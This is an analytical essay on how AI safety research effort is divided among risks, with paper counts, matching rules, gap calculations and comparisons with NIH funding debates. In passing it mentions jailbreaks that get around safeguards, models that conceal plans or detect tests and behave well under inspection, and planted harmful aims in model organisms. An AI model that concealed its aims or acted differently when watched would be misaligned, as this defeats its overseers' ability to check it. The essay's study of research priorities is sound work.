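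Arb Research also estimates what share of staff at five large AI companies works on safety teams. The estimates are upper limits, ranging from less than 1% to less than 5%. They probably leave out people who do some safety work on other teams, and they don't show how the safety teams divide their time.

Researchers need computing power for many experiments on advanced models, but it is the least visible of the four measures. There is no public breakdown of how AI companies divide it between safety and capabilities, let alone between different safety problems. Companies' promises are a poor substitute for records of what researchers used. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate, over four years, a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control very powerful AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024.

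Even with full records, computing power would be a misleading measure of research on some topics. Retraining a large model to see whether dangerous knowledge comes back takes a lot of computing power, while a mathematical proof or a survey of fraud victims takes almost none. A single training run can also make a model both safer and more capable, and someone would have to decide how much of the computing power to count as safety research.

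### Money

A funder would probably most like to know how others spend their money, and the records are incomplete. Philanthropists and governments announce many of their grants, but companies generally don't publish their safety budgets, and there is no reliable public figure for their spending by topic.

A public tally from 2026 lists about $764 million in individual grants for AI safety since 2005. The largest philanthropic sources are Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, with $177 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $144 million. Most of the government money came in 2023 or later. It includes about $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute and its predecessor, $74 million from ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, and $36.5 million for Canada's AI safety institute.

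These totals depend on the method of counting. Open Philanthropy's figure rises from $177 million to about $305 million if one adds up its reported yearly totals instead of the individual grants. The tally also mixes different kinds of funding, since a government may announce a budget covering several years while a foundation reports a grant to one laboratory.

The breakdown by topic is even weaker. The largest category, "field-building", received $326 million (43% of the total) and covers fellowships, funds and new institutions. It includes large sums for the UK institute, which tests models and does its own research. Evaluations received about $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025, and another $84 million has no specific topic.

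The tally includes only $1 million for interpretability. If that were all the funding, each of the 657 interpretability papers at the three big conferences would have cost less than $1,600. Most of the money must come from elsewhere, such as company budgets, university salaries, and grants to laboratories that work on several topics. Comparing the $1 million for interpretability with the $97 million for evaluations would therefore show how grants are labelled rather than how much is spent on each field.

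The Alignment Project, an international funding coalition led by the UK's AI Security Institute, shows how little an announcement may reveal. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects added in the coalition's first round. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, is giving each project $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The total is $660,000 for the first year, or $1.32 million if all four continue, and neither figure matches the $1 million in the headline. The researchers also get computing resources and expert support, but Brooks does not state what these are worth.

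Of the four projects, one uses game theory to seek guarantees about groups of AI agents. Another asks whether further training can reliably correct a model that has started to misbehave, and a third uses simulated physics data to study how models learn. The last applies statistics to failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Brooks mentions jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards, among these failures. Funding labelled "alignment" may therefore also help to prevent misuse, so an analyst would need the project descriptions as well as the programme's name. These grants are only the Canadian part of the round and can't show how the whole round is divided.

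Slightly more is known about companies' joint spending than about their individual spending. The AI Safety Fund, which is attached to the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gave about $9 million in 2024 and 2025 for evaluations of biological, cyber and agent-related risks. Six engineers with a large computing budget could spend more than half of that in a year, so the figure is a poor measure of the companies' total effort.

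### The level of safety research

The evidence on how much safety research is done is better than the evidence on how it divides among topics, at least for papers. These are the results of the three-conference count for selected years.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
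| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Silva's ten conferences show a similar rise, from 34 papers (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. In both counts, the largest proportional yearly increase came between 2023 and 2024, after chatbots had come into wide use.

Many arguments about how much AI safety research is done still rely on an older estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety. Bengio and other researchers cited it in *Science* in 2024, when they called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use.

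The 1–3% estimate no longer describes the leading conferences. However, comparing it with the 8.3% figure doesn't show how much the share has risen, because the estimate covers AI publications in general and the later figure covers three selective conferences. The share also depends on how safety is defined. With Chalkidis and Søgaard's keywords, safety already made up about 9% of papers in 2022, before the estimate appeared in *Science*. The large rise within a single count is better evidence of growth.

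Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a safety organisation or funder tracked in the three-conference count. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the researchers could retrieve had such a link, or 16%. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of these links, which would not change the result much. Some of the newcomers may have changed what they work on, while others may have continued much the same work and begun to call it safety. These two cases are hard to tell apart when papers are classified by title and abstract.

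Nobody can check whether any company has come close to spending a third of its research budget on safety without seeing the companies' accounts. The available proxies are well below a third. Safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five companies in Arb Research's review, and safety and reliability papers make up 15% of the company papers that Strauss and colleagues counted, even with their broad definition. Neither figure measures spending, and a safety team with an unusually large allowance of computing power could take up a much larger share of the budget than of the staff.

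A rising share of safety papers is also compatible with the complaint in the second edition of the Singapore Consensus that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. Safety's share of papers at the three conferences quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, but the yearly number of safety papers grew by 643 while the number of other papers grew by 4,987, nearly eight times as much.

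## Matching research to risks and calculating the gap

To compare a count of papers with a list of risks, an analyst must first assign each paper to a risk. Researchers mostly describe their papers by method, while the International AI Safety Report sorts risks by cause. The Singapore Consensus has headings that mostly follow the stages of a system's life.

One method can also address several risks. Suppose a team builds a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags statements that the model makes but internally represents as false. The team's abstract mentions chatbots that invent court cases, but the detector might also catch a model that conceals its plans from its developers, or one that somebody has set up to deceive voters. The analyst could reasonably file the paper under reliability, loss of control, or influence and manipulation.

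### Three matching rules

Under a *named-harm rule*, a paper counts towards the main risk that its title or abstract mentions. The detector paper counts once, under reliability. Anyone can check this by rereading the abstract, but the result depends on what researchers choose to mention. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count, 37% mention no harm. The analyst has to decide whether to keep these roughly 800 papers in the total.

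Under a *possible-benefit rule*, a paper counts towards every risk that its method could reduce, so the detector paper counts three times. This rule gives credit to work with general uses. But it also requires analysts to predict whether methods would reduce harms they have never been tried against, and an imaginative analyst can connect almost any paper with almost any risk.

Under a *splitting rule*, the analyst divides one unit of credit per paper among the risks. The detector paper might count as a third of a paper under each of its three headings. The fractions are usually guesses, since nobody knows whether the detector would help equally with all three.

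All three rules fit one formula. If *c*(*p*, *i*) is the credit that paper *p* gives to risk *i*, and there are *N* papers, the actual share of the risk is

*a*ᵢ = [*c*(1, *i*) + *c*(2, *i*) + … + *c*(*N*, *i*)] / *N*

The named-harm rule gives a paper a credit of 1 for one risk and 0 for the rest. The possible-benefit rule gives it 1 for every risk its method could reduce, and the splitting rule divides a total credit of 1 among risks.

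The possible-benefit rule creates a problem for the gap because its shares can add up to more than 100%, while target shares cannot. If two risks each have a target of 50%, and every paper could help with both, each risk has an actual share of 100%. Both then seem to get twice as much research as they should, which makes no sense because dividing effort differently could not give every risk too large a share.

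### Loss of control in the 2,182 papers

Silva's count shows how much the rule matters. The published totals are by topic, not by harm, so a topic has to stand in for the harm its papers name. The closest match for the named-harm rule is the 28 papers that Silva treats as research on catastrophic risk.

For the possible-benefit rule, suppose all research on interpretability and alignment training could reduce the risk of losing control. Interpretability might reveal a model's hidden aims, and alignment training is meant to give it the right ones. Together, these two topics contain 1,159 papers. For the splitting rule, suppose half the credit for these papers goes to loss of control and half to other risks.

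The table compares the results with the two equal-weight targets for the 2026 Report, 12.5% (eight risks) and 16.7% (three categories). The gaps are in percentage points.

| Rule | Papers | Actual share | Gap from 12.5% | Gap from 16.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named harm | 28 | 1.3% | −11.2 | −15.4 |
| Splitting | 579.5 | 26.6% | +14.1 | +9.9 |
| Possible benefit | 1,159 | 53.1% | +40.6 | +36.4 |

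Loss of control goes from severe neglect to a large excess, although the papers are the same in every row. (The last two rows leave out the 28 papers in the first. Including them would add 1.3 points to each share.)

The first row's count of 28 papers could be too high or too low. One of the papers concerns biological risk, which belongs under malicious use in the Report, and some of the 11 on dangerous capabilities may concern weapons or cyberattacks. Without these two topics, 16 papers remain. If all 113 papers on scalable oversight and all 18 on monitoring mentioned loss of control, the total would rise from 28 to 159, or 7.3%, which is still below both targets. Silva's totals also count each paper only under its primary topic, although the coding scheme allowed a secondary one, so they leave out papers whose secondary topic is control.

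The other two rows depend on how generous the analyst is. Silva counts interpretability research as safety research if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even when the researchers study only toy models. Some of these papers are far from helping anyone keep control of an AI system. Only 2% of interpretability abstracts mention harm to people, compared with 17% of alignment training abstracts. This doesn't prove the research is irrelevant, because Silva did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone as harm to people.

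The scopes also differ, because Silva's definition of safety is so narrow that few of the 2,182 papers could fall under reliability or systemic risks. A fairer comparison would use only the four malicious use risks and loss of control. If these five risks count equally, the target for loss of control is 20%. If the analyst keeps the category weights, loss of control weighs half as much as malicious use, and its target is 33.3%. The splitting rule gives loss of control a share of 26.6%, which is above the first target and below the second.

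The analyst can calculate how many of the 1,159 papers would have to count for loss of control to reach each target, instead of assuming that half do. This calculation includes the 28 papers from the named-harm rule.

| Target for loss of control | Fraction of the 1,159 papers needed |
|---|---|
| 12.5% (eight risks) | 21% |
| 16.7% (three categories) | 29% |
| 20% (five risks within Silva's scope) | 35% |
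| 33.3% (two categories within Silva's scope) | 60% |

She can then estimate the fraction by reading a random sample of the papers. If she reads 100 and decides that 40 bear on loss of control, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the fraction by her criteria is probably between 30% and 50%. That would mean an excess against the first two targets, a shortfall against the last, and no clear answer against 20%. This takes a few days and is much better than arguing about whether interpretability counts as research on loss of control.

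The matching rule affects trends too. In Silva's data, the number of papers on interpretability and monitoring rose from 19 in 2020 to about 417 in 2025, but their combined share of safety papers fell from 55.9% to 32.5% because the field as a whole grew faster. An analyst who counts both topics as research on loss of control and looks only at shares could report that the field was turning away from that risk.

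### Malicious use in the same papers

Red-teaming is the largest topic with an obvious connection to malicious use, since many red-teamers play the part of an attacker. Of the 422 red-teaming abstracts, 22% mention harm to people. This is only a rough estimate of the share that name malicious use, because the harm could be accidental and the figure excludes abstracts that mention only catastrophic risk. The targets for malicious use are 50% (it covers four of the Report's eight risks) and 33.3% (it is one of three categories).

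| Rule for red-teaming | Papers | Actual share | Gap from 50% | Gap from 33.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named harm | about 93 | 4.3% | −45.7 | −29.1 |
| Splitting, half to malicious use | 211 | 9.7% | −40.3 | −23.7 |
| Possible benefit | 422 | 19.3% | −30.7 | −14.0 |

The result for malicious use depends on which topics are counted, even though it falls short in every row and so looks firmer than the result for loss of control. Adversarial robustness, safeguards, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk could all reduce misuse, and adding them brings the total to 685 papers, or 31.4%. Developers also use alignment training to make models refuse harmful requests. Counting just 43 of the 398 papers on alignment training would put malicious use above the 33.3% target, and counting all of them would raise its share to 49.6%.

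The analyst has counted alignment training in full under both malicious use and loss of control, so those two shares add up to 102.7% before she counts any papers under reliability. She should either split the credit for alignment training between the risks or stop comparing these shares with targets that add up to 100%.

### The same papers under the Singapore headings

Most of Silva's topics have an obvious place in the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus.

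| Research area | Topics from Silva's count | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Harm and dangerous-capability evaluations, audits, scheming, forecasting, biological risk | 136 | 6.2% |
| Development | Interpretability, red-teaming, alignment training, adversarial robustness, theory of agents, multi-agent safety, model organisms | 1,767 | 81.0% |
| Control | Safeguards, scalable oversight, monitoring, control | 257 | 11.8% |
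| Societal resilience | None | 0 | 0% |

The other 22 papers concern policy and the welfare of AI systems.

The low share of papers on risk assessment depends on how papers are classified, but the apparent lack of papers on societal resilience does not. The Consensus lists red-teaming under development, as a way to check that a system works as specified, but many red-teamers would say that they assess risks. Moving the 422 red-teaming papers to risk assessment would raise its share from 6.2% to 25.6%. The share for control is just as sensitive to classification. Interpretability could help people monitor a running system, and if all 761 interpretability papers also counted towards control, its share would be 46.7%.

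Reclassifying papers in a similar way would not fill the gap in societal resilience. Adding the 21 papers on policy and governance would bring its share to 1%. Silva's separate ethics class has more candidates, including 190 papers on copyright, consent and provenance and 187 on misinformation and public discourse. Some of these probably deal with watermarks or with detecting AI-generated content, which the Consensus lists under resilience. Even if all 377 belonged there, resilience would make up 15.6% of the enlarged total. Research on screening DNA orders is also unlikely to appear at machine-learning conferences, so other venues may have more work on resilience.

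### How other researchers have matched research to risks

Two reviews by the same pair of researchers show how much the results depend on the list of risks. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) selected 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from 2,783 search results up to November 2023. They read the full texts and separately coded the risks each paper addressed and the risks its proposed methods mitigated, which is close to applying both the named-harm rule and the possible-benefit rule. Their final list has eight types of risk and builds on an earlier list from DeepMind.

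These types, however, are technical failures rather than harms to people. The most common was "noise and outliers", where a system handles faulty or unusual data poorly, followed by a lack of monitoring. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh give interpretability as an example under lack of monitoring and machine unlearning as one under system misspecification, but in the Singapore Consensus unlearning is largely a defence against misuse. Of the eight types, only adversarial attacks plainly involve an attacker. An analyst who sorted these counts into the Report's categories would therefore find little under malicious use, even if researchers had hoped their methods would prevent it.

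In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assigned up to three categories to each of 3,555 papers, half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, so their category counts can add up to more than the number of papers. One author labelled every paper twice from its title and abstract, first using the categories of the paper's own field and then a combined list from both fields. The combined list is a sensible precaution, because one field's list may have no category for a harm that the other field studies. The papers were in random order and the categories were reshuffled each time, so that tiredness or a habit of choosing the first option would not favour any risk. But because only one person did the labelling, we can't tell whether someone else would have chosen the same labels.

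Other researchers use an existing list of risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a collection of more than 1,600 risks from the literature, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) uses it to map the risks that OpenAI prioritises for testing. The paper's stated reasons are that the repository is recent, thorough and apparently credible among people who work on AI safety. Using an existing list at least makes it harder for researchers to choose categories that produce the result they want.

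*Regulating AI* (2026) uses the same repository to compare the risks in reports by committees in US states with those in the research literature. The researchers mapped each risk in a report to one or more subdomains. They then compared the percentage of committee reports that mention a risk with the percentage of the repository's sources that do. Multiple labels don't distort this comparison, because neither set of percentages has to add up to 100%. They would distort a comparison with target shares, which do have to add up to 100%. The researchers point out that the repository's sources were chosen for their focus on categorising risks, while some committee reports hardly discuss risks.

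Existing risk lists don't always fit the studies being coded. For *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), a researcher tried to code studies of under-18s with a list of 84 risks in six categories, and found that the list had no adequate place for some of the risks and countermeasures in the studies. The team then linked each family of countermeasures to the risks it addressed in the papers describing it. This is a named-harm rule for solutions instead of papers, and it could help an analyst decide which risks a method plausibly addresses.

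*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies a similar rule to tests of AI systems, sorting them by the type of risk they are meant to detect. Its four types depend on how aware people are of a risk and how well they understand it. The review finds systematic imbalances in what the tests cover. But these types don't match the Report's categories, since misuse and loss of control each include both well-understood and poorly understood dangers. An imbalance between the types therefore can't show whether misuse or loss of control gets too little attention.

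### A procedure for claiming a gap

The analyst should fix the headings, matching rules and targets before she sees any totals. She should also write down which result would count against her claim, as Silva did for three expectations about research on race. The headings may not fit, as happened in the youth review, so she can first try them on a small batch of papers, revise them, and leave that batch out of the final count.

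Two people should then code the papers, or a random sample of them, without seeing each other's labels. They should report how often they agree and also correct this figure for chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of papers on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder marks 20% of papers as relevant to loss of control, and they agree on 85% of all papers. By chance alone they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%, so κ is (0.85 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.53. This is only moderate agreement.

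The two language models that Silva compared also agreed on 85% of papers when sorting them into topic groups, but κ for that task was 0.83, because chance agreement is much lower with many groups. This is good evidence that the topic labels are stable, but not that the matching of papers to risks is, because two coders can agree that a paper is about interpretability and still disagree about whether it helps with loss of control. Someone should also read some of the papers on which the coders agree. Silva had a person check only the disagreements and acknowledges that this misses cases where both models were wrong.

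The analyst should publish the labels and the full range of shares, and claim a gap only if its sign is the same under every reasonable rule and target. "Reasonable" needs limits, since a critic could always reverse the sign by crediting every paper to one risk. One workable limit is to require a sentence for each credited paper explaining how its method would reduce the harm, and to drop the credit if the second coder finds the explanation far-fetched.

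On this test, the 2,182 papers are not evidence that loss of control gets too little research or too much. The result for malicious use also depends on choices about alignment training and the target. Even with a share of 49.6%, malicious use falls short of both equal-weight targets within Silva's scope (80% and 66.7%). But those targets are high because the Report has four headings for malicious use, and the expert estimates that Saeri and colleagues collected can support a target as low as 35%. Societal resilience is the only clear case, because its share stays below an equal-weight target of 25% under every rule tried here. A critic can therefore claim a gap at these ten conferences, though there may be good reasons for it.

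## Deciding whether a gap is a misallocation

For decades, medical researchers have compared research spending with need, which is usually measured by the burden of disease, meaning the death and illness that each disease causes. The people who control the budgets have responded to these comparisons. Their debate is a useful guide for anyone who has found a gap in AI safety research and wants to know whether moving effort into it would reduce more harm.

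### NIH spending and the burden of disease

In the 1990s, members of Congress raised concerns that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, was not directing its money to the diseases that did the most harm. Gross, Anderson and Powe tested this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1999 by comparing NIH spending on 29 conditions with six measures of burden. Bioprocess Online's *Funding Priorities Under Scrutiny* (1999) lists these as the number of people with a disease, new cases, deaths, years of life lost, days in hospital, and disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). DALYs add the years lost to early death to the years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity.

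Spending had no clear relationship with the number of patients, new cases or hospital days, and only a weak one with deaths and years of life lost. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) tracked spending best, but explained only 39% of its variation between diseases. The choice of measure could also change whether a disease seemed underfunded. Depression seemed well funded relative to the few deaths it causes, but underfunded relative to the disability it causes.

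*NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) repeated the comparison with NIH spending in 2006, and this time DALYs explained 33% of the variation in spending. Dividing its spending figures by its estimates of North American burden shows how much the choice of measure matters.

| Condition | NIH spending, 2006 | Per death | Per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
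| AIDS | $2,902 million | about $207,000 | $4,980 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | $398 million | $750 | $131 |
| Depression | $335 million | about $335,000 | $73 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | $67 million | $510 | $41 |

The NIH spent about 450 times as much per death on depression as on ischaemic heart disease, the kind that causes heart attacks, but only a little over half as much per disability-adjusted life year (DALY).

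Gillum and colleagues conclude that depression received $719 million too little and AIDS $2.5 billion too much. Their standard is what the NIH typically spent on a disease with the same burden, and that amount rose by only 37% with each doubling of DALYs. Depression should have received about $1.05 billion by that standard, whereas dividing the same money strictly in proportion to DALYs would have given it about $2 billion. Fitting a line through actual spending on AI safety would likewise show an analyst which problems depart from the field's usual spending, but not which ones miss a target share.

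Whether a condition appears overfunded or underfunded can also depend on the model. Five of the 29 conditions switch when the model assigns no money to a disease with no burden and also accounts for hospital stays and charges. Conditions around birth, for example, go from $297 million overfunded to $194 million underfunded.

Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, extended the comparison to 2019 and added the earlier data. With HIV included, DALYs explained almost none of the variation in any year, even in the 2006 spending for which Gillum and colleagues had found 33%. The results probably differ mainly because Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, which reduce the influence of HIV's enormous budget, while Carter and Gevorkian used plain percentages. When Carter and Gevorkian left HIV out, DALYs explained about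 13% on average. The analyses disagree even though they cover only one agency's published spending.

AIDS stays well above its expected funding in every version, including those that use worldwide or projected burden. This is the clearest gap in the data, but it might not be a misallocation. Carter and Gevorkian note that HIV drugs prepared the way for similar treatments for hepatitis C, and that scientists learned a good deal about the immune system from HIV research. They leave open whether such benefits explain the high funding.

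### The 10/90 gap

In a better-known claim, the Commission on Health Research for Development estimated in 1990 that about 5% of the $30 billion spent worldwide on health research in 1986 went to the problems of developing countries, which had 93% of the world's burden of preventable deaths. The term "10/90 gap" came some years later, according to a summary of the Global Forum for Health Research's *Monitoring Financial Flows for Health Research 2007* (2007).

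Stevens (2004), in *Diseases of poverty and the 10/90 Gap*, a pamphlet for a London think tank, calls the claim incorrect. He points out that cancer, heart disease and other non-communicable diseases made up over 60% of the global burden, so research on them helps the poor as well as the rich. Tropical diseases caused 0.5% of deaths in the poorest countries. Stevens concludes that the real problem is access, because most of the large killers already had treatments or vaccines. Vaccines against common childhood diseases had existed for at least 50 years, yet in 2000 only 53% of children in sub-Saharan Africa had received the one against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

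The vaccine example is convincing, because a new whooping cough vaccine would not reach children whom the existing one doesn't reach. The figure for tropical diseases is less convincing, because it leaves out malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, which by Stevens's own account caused nearly 18% of the disease burden in the poorest countries. Access can also be partly a research problem, since a poor country may need a cheaper successor to a drug it can't afford.

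*The mismatch between the health research and development (R&D) that is needed* (Viergever, 2013) defends a more careful version of the claim, in which the need for research depends on the disease burden, whether people need new knowledge or products, and what research is already under way. Viergever's figures show why burden alone is not enough. In 2011, leprosy received about $1,400 of research money per DALY and diarrhoeal diseases $2. But leprosy's burden was so small that $8 million produced that figure, and diarrhoea already had a cheap treatment, oral rehydration, so the 700-to-1 ratio can't show whether a scientist should switch from leprosy to diarrhoea.

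Knowing how a gap came about helps in judging whether it is a misallocation. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe et al., 2020) compared papers from 2010–2014 with the burden of 134 diseases. Diseases that mostly affect rich countries had about ten times as many papers per disability-adjusted life year as diseases that occur almost only in poorer ones. Rich countries produced nearly 80% of the papers but had 10% of the burden, and their researchers mostly studied diseases common at home. The priorities of 23 large drug companies closely matched those of public research, although one might expect public money to fill the gaps that the market leaves.

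Yegros-Yegros and colleagues also looked at academic rewards and found that, in middle-income countries, researchers who studied the diseases of rich countries received more citations. Prestigious journals, however, were no less likely to publish papers on the diseases of poor countries. The study can't prove that any of these incentives caused the gap, and it did not examine which diseases were easier to make progress on. Still, we have more reason to suspect a misallocation when citations and profits reward other work than when nobody has a promising idea. Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect that similar incentives are behind the shortage of work on chatbots and mental health.

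### Five tests for an AI safety gap

Harold Varmus, who directed the NIH in 1999, found the correlation between funding and DALYs reassuring. But he acknowledged, as Bioprocess Online reported, that funding could differ tenfold between diseases with seemingly similar burdens. He attributed the differences to the limits of DALYs, inconsistent records and spending by other funders.

The NIH had also published criteria for setting priorities. Besides public health needs, they included the quality of the research, the potential for progress, a diverse portfolio, and support for people and equipment. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which Congress had asked to review the process, judged these criteria reasonable in *Criteria for Priority Setting* (National Academies Press, 1998). The committee also asked the NIH to make clear how it applied them and to evaluate the results. The request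 mattered because a funder can defend almost any budget by saying that the scientific opportunities were better elsewhere. The usual explanations for a gap are useful as tests only if checking them could show that the person offering them is wrong.

**Would more money buy progress?** The NIH considers it wasteful to spend more on a disease with "neither promising pathways to follow nor an adequate number of qualified investigators". Lichtenberg (1997), in *The Allocation of Publicly-funded Biomedical Research*, argues that spending should depend on the relative costs of different kinds of research as well as their benefits, and adds that analysts usually have data on neither. An AI safety funder can get some evidence by checking what the last few grants produced and whether good proposals were rejected only for lack of money. If qualified researchers are scarce, the first grants may have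 to pay for training.

**Is research the constraint?** Yegros-Yegros and colleagues give the example of complications in childbirth, where medical solutions exist but do not reach some of the women who need them. For an AI risk, research is probably the constraint if companies would adopt a good solution once researchers published it. If companies already ignore a solution that works, regulation or better incentives may help more than further work on solutions. Studying why companies ignore it is still research, so the answer may also be to fund a different kind of research.

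**Does someone else already do the work?** The Institute of Medicine's committee wrote that the NIH should not fund research that industry would support. *Financing of U.S. Biomedical Research and New Drug Approvals across Therapeutic Areas* (2009) found that industry was the main funder in five of eight areas of medicine, including heart and lung disease, from 1995 to 2005. The NIH was the main funder for HIV, other infectious diseases and cancer. Heart disease may therefore look more neglected than it is when only NIH money is counted. This doesn't explain diabetes, which received $390 million more than expected from the NIH even though industry was also the main funder of research on hormonal diseases.

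AI safety work that seems to be missing may be funded by a company that publishes nothing, or done in a field with its own journals. Economists study the effects of AI on jobs, biosecurity researchers work on screening DNA orders, and much work on cyberattacks is presented at security conferences or stays inside security firms. A count of machine-learning papers would miss most of this work.

**Does one method serve many risks?** Basic science makes up about 55% of NIH spending, and Gillum and colleagues write that much of it is hard to credit to a particular disease. The Institute of Medicine's committee cites research on dopamine receptors, which may help people with Parkinson's disease even if the grant's title never mentions the disease. For AI safety, the analyst should ask for evidence that a method works on the second risk, not just its inventors' hopes, and apply the same standard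 to every risk. If she credits interpretability with reducing loss of control, she should also credit it with making chatbots more reliable wherever it has done so.

**Is effort merely lagging a recent change?** The NIH could not respond to new priorities at once, because projects it had already approved could tie up money for five years or more. It is easy to blame a gap on lag, but the claim can be checked. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, matched 8.6 million papers from 1999–2021 with the global burden of disease. The mismatch fell by half between 1999 and 2019, but almost entirely because the burden had changed. The division of research among diseases had hardly changed, and there was no sign that it followed the burden even ten years later.

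Research can shift quickly in an emergency. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the category that includes COVID-19, rose from 3% of disease research in 2019 to 12–14% in 2020 and 2021. But sudden growth may partly reflect existing work being relabeled. Carter and Gevorkian report that when Congress sharply increased funding for Alzheimer's disease, some researchers mentioned the disease in grants that had little to do with it. Anyone who says that AI safety research is catching up should name a date by which the new work should be visible, then check what the papers are about.

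All five tests fit into one estimate of how much harm a grant would avert:

*V* = *p* × *n* × (*h*₁*u*₁*r*₁ + *h*₂*u*₂*r*₂ + …)

Here *p* is the chance that the project succeeds, and *n* is the chance that nobody else would have produced the result in time. For each risk, *h* is the expected harm, *u* is the share of that harm in places that would adopt the result, and *r* is the fraction of the harm in those places that the result would prevent. The test of progress concerns *p*, and the test of adoption concerns *u*. Private work, work in other fields and research that is about to catch up all lower *n*. A method that helps with several risks has a term in the brackets for each one.

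### Loss of control

Whether loss of control has a gap depends on the matching rule, but a funder still has to decide about the next grant. Some evidence suggests that more funding would lead to progress. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, experts rated tests for deception and the monitoring of AI agents as tractable, though they disagreed sharply about some more ambitious work. Some models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes new tests more valuable but also harder to build. AI control, which had at most 50 full-time people by Arb Research's estimate, could probably use a few million dollars more, but several hundred million might be hard to spend well without first training people.

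Research seems to be a constraint here, because there is not yet a reliable test for a model that conceals its abilities. Once a test exists, adoption would be simpler than for many other risks, as long as only a few companies build the most capable models. But Bengio and colleagues believe established methods could have prevented some recent incidents. If they are right, companies needed a stronger reason to use the methods they already had.

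The test for private work is the hardest to apply. The companies have the newest models, the computing power and much of the expertise, and they may do a good deal of unpublished work on loss of control. In medicine, this would be a reason not to spend public money on the same work. It is a weaker reason here, because a company that tests its own model has an interest in the result. An outside group that repeats the company's test may add something even if it uses the same method. Computer security specialists also have long experience of confining untrusted software, although ordinary programs do not detect an inspection and behave well because of it, as an AI model might.

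Some of the biggest topics in AI safety, above all interpretability and alignment training, could help prevent loss of control. One way to check is with model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a harmful aim. If an interpretability team can find an aim that other researchers planted, its method deserves some credit for addressing loss of control. That credit is speculative if the team has only explained how a small model does arithmetic.

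Lag may plausibly explain part of any shortage, because some of the warning signs in the 2026 Singapore Consensus are too recent for counts that end in 2025 to show how researchers responded. The conference count that runs into 2026 includes 43 papers on scheming and control, while Silva's count, which ends in 2025, includes 16. Growth may account for some of the difference, but the two counts also differ in method.

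The strongest argument for spending more is that the harm could be permanent. People can study most failures afterward and fund the missing research, but they might not get that chance after a loss of control, so the research has to be done beforehand. A few specific projects also look useful and affordable.

A critic can reply that much of the field already works on the problem under other names, and that companies do an unknown amount of additional work on it. Detailed threat models are also missing. Without them, a funder could pay for excellent tests of abilities that turn out not to matter, while people lose money to voice clones today. This is a good argument against raising the budget for everything with "loss of control" in its title, but a weaker one against funding threat models, independent tests and training for a few more people, which would address the critic's complaint.

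### Image-based abuse

For sexual deepfakes and other image-based abuse, the result of the first test depends on the project. Another detection method may add little to a fairly mature science, while better safeguards for open-weight models would address an unsolved problem. A funder could pay for a version of the biological-hazard filtering experiment on an image model, to measure how much retraining it takes to restore the model's ability to undress people in photos. The experiment might fail, but the findings would matter for every later release.

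Adoption is the main obstacle for detection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a detector catches 60% of abusive images on the platforms that use it, and that these platforms carry 20% of all such images. The detector then stops 12% of the total. Improving its catch rate to 80% would raise that to 16%. A law or industry agreement that extended the original detector to platforms carrying 60% of the images would raise it to 36%, without any new science. An analyst who found few papers on detection and asked for more would be addressing the smaller problem.

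The papers may also have been published elsewhere. Detecting a fake image is largely a computer vision problem, and none of Silva's ten conferences specialises in that field. Criminologists, child protection organisations, police laboratories and the platforms also work on image-based abuse. A low count at AI safety venues is therefore very weak evidence of neglect, and anyone claiming neglect should first search the computer vision literature and the work of these other groups.

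Several methods help with more than one risk. Watermarks and labels can help against both political deception and abuse. Safeguards that survive retraining could protect a model from people who want to build a weapon or make fake nude images of a classmate. Progress on one risk may carry over to another, but an analyst can't assume it will. Removing text about viruses from a language model's training data is a different task from removing an ability that an image model may develop by combining innocent pictures of bodies and faces.

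Research lag explains less of the gap for fake sexual images than for loss of control. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report covered these images in January 2025, and many people have already been victims. Researchers may still need time to study the newest open-weight image models, though.

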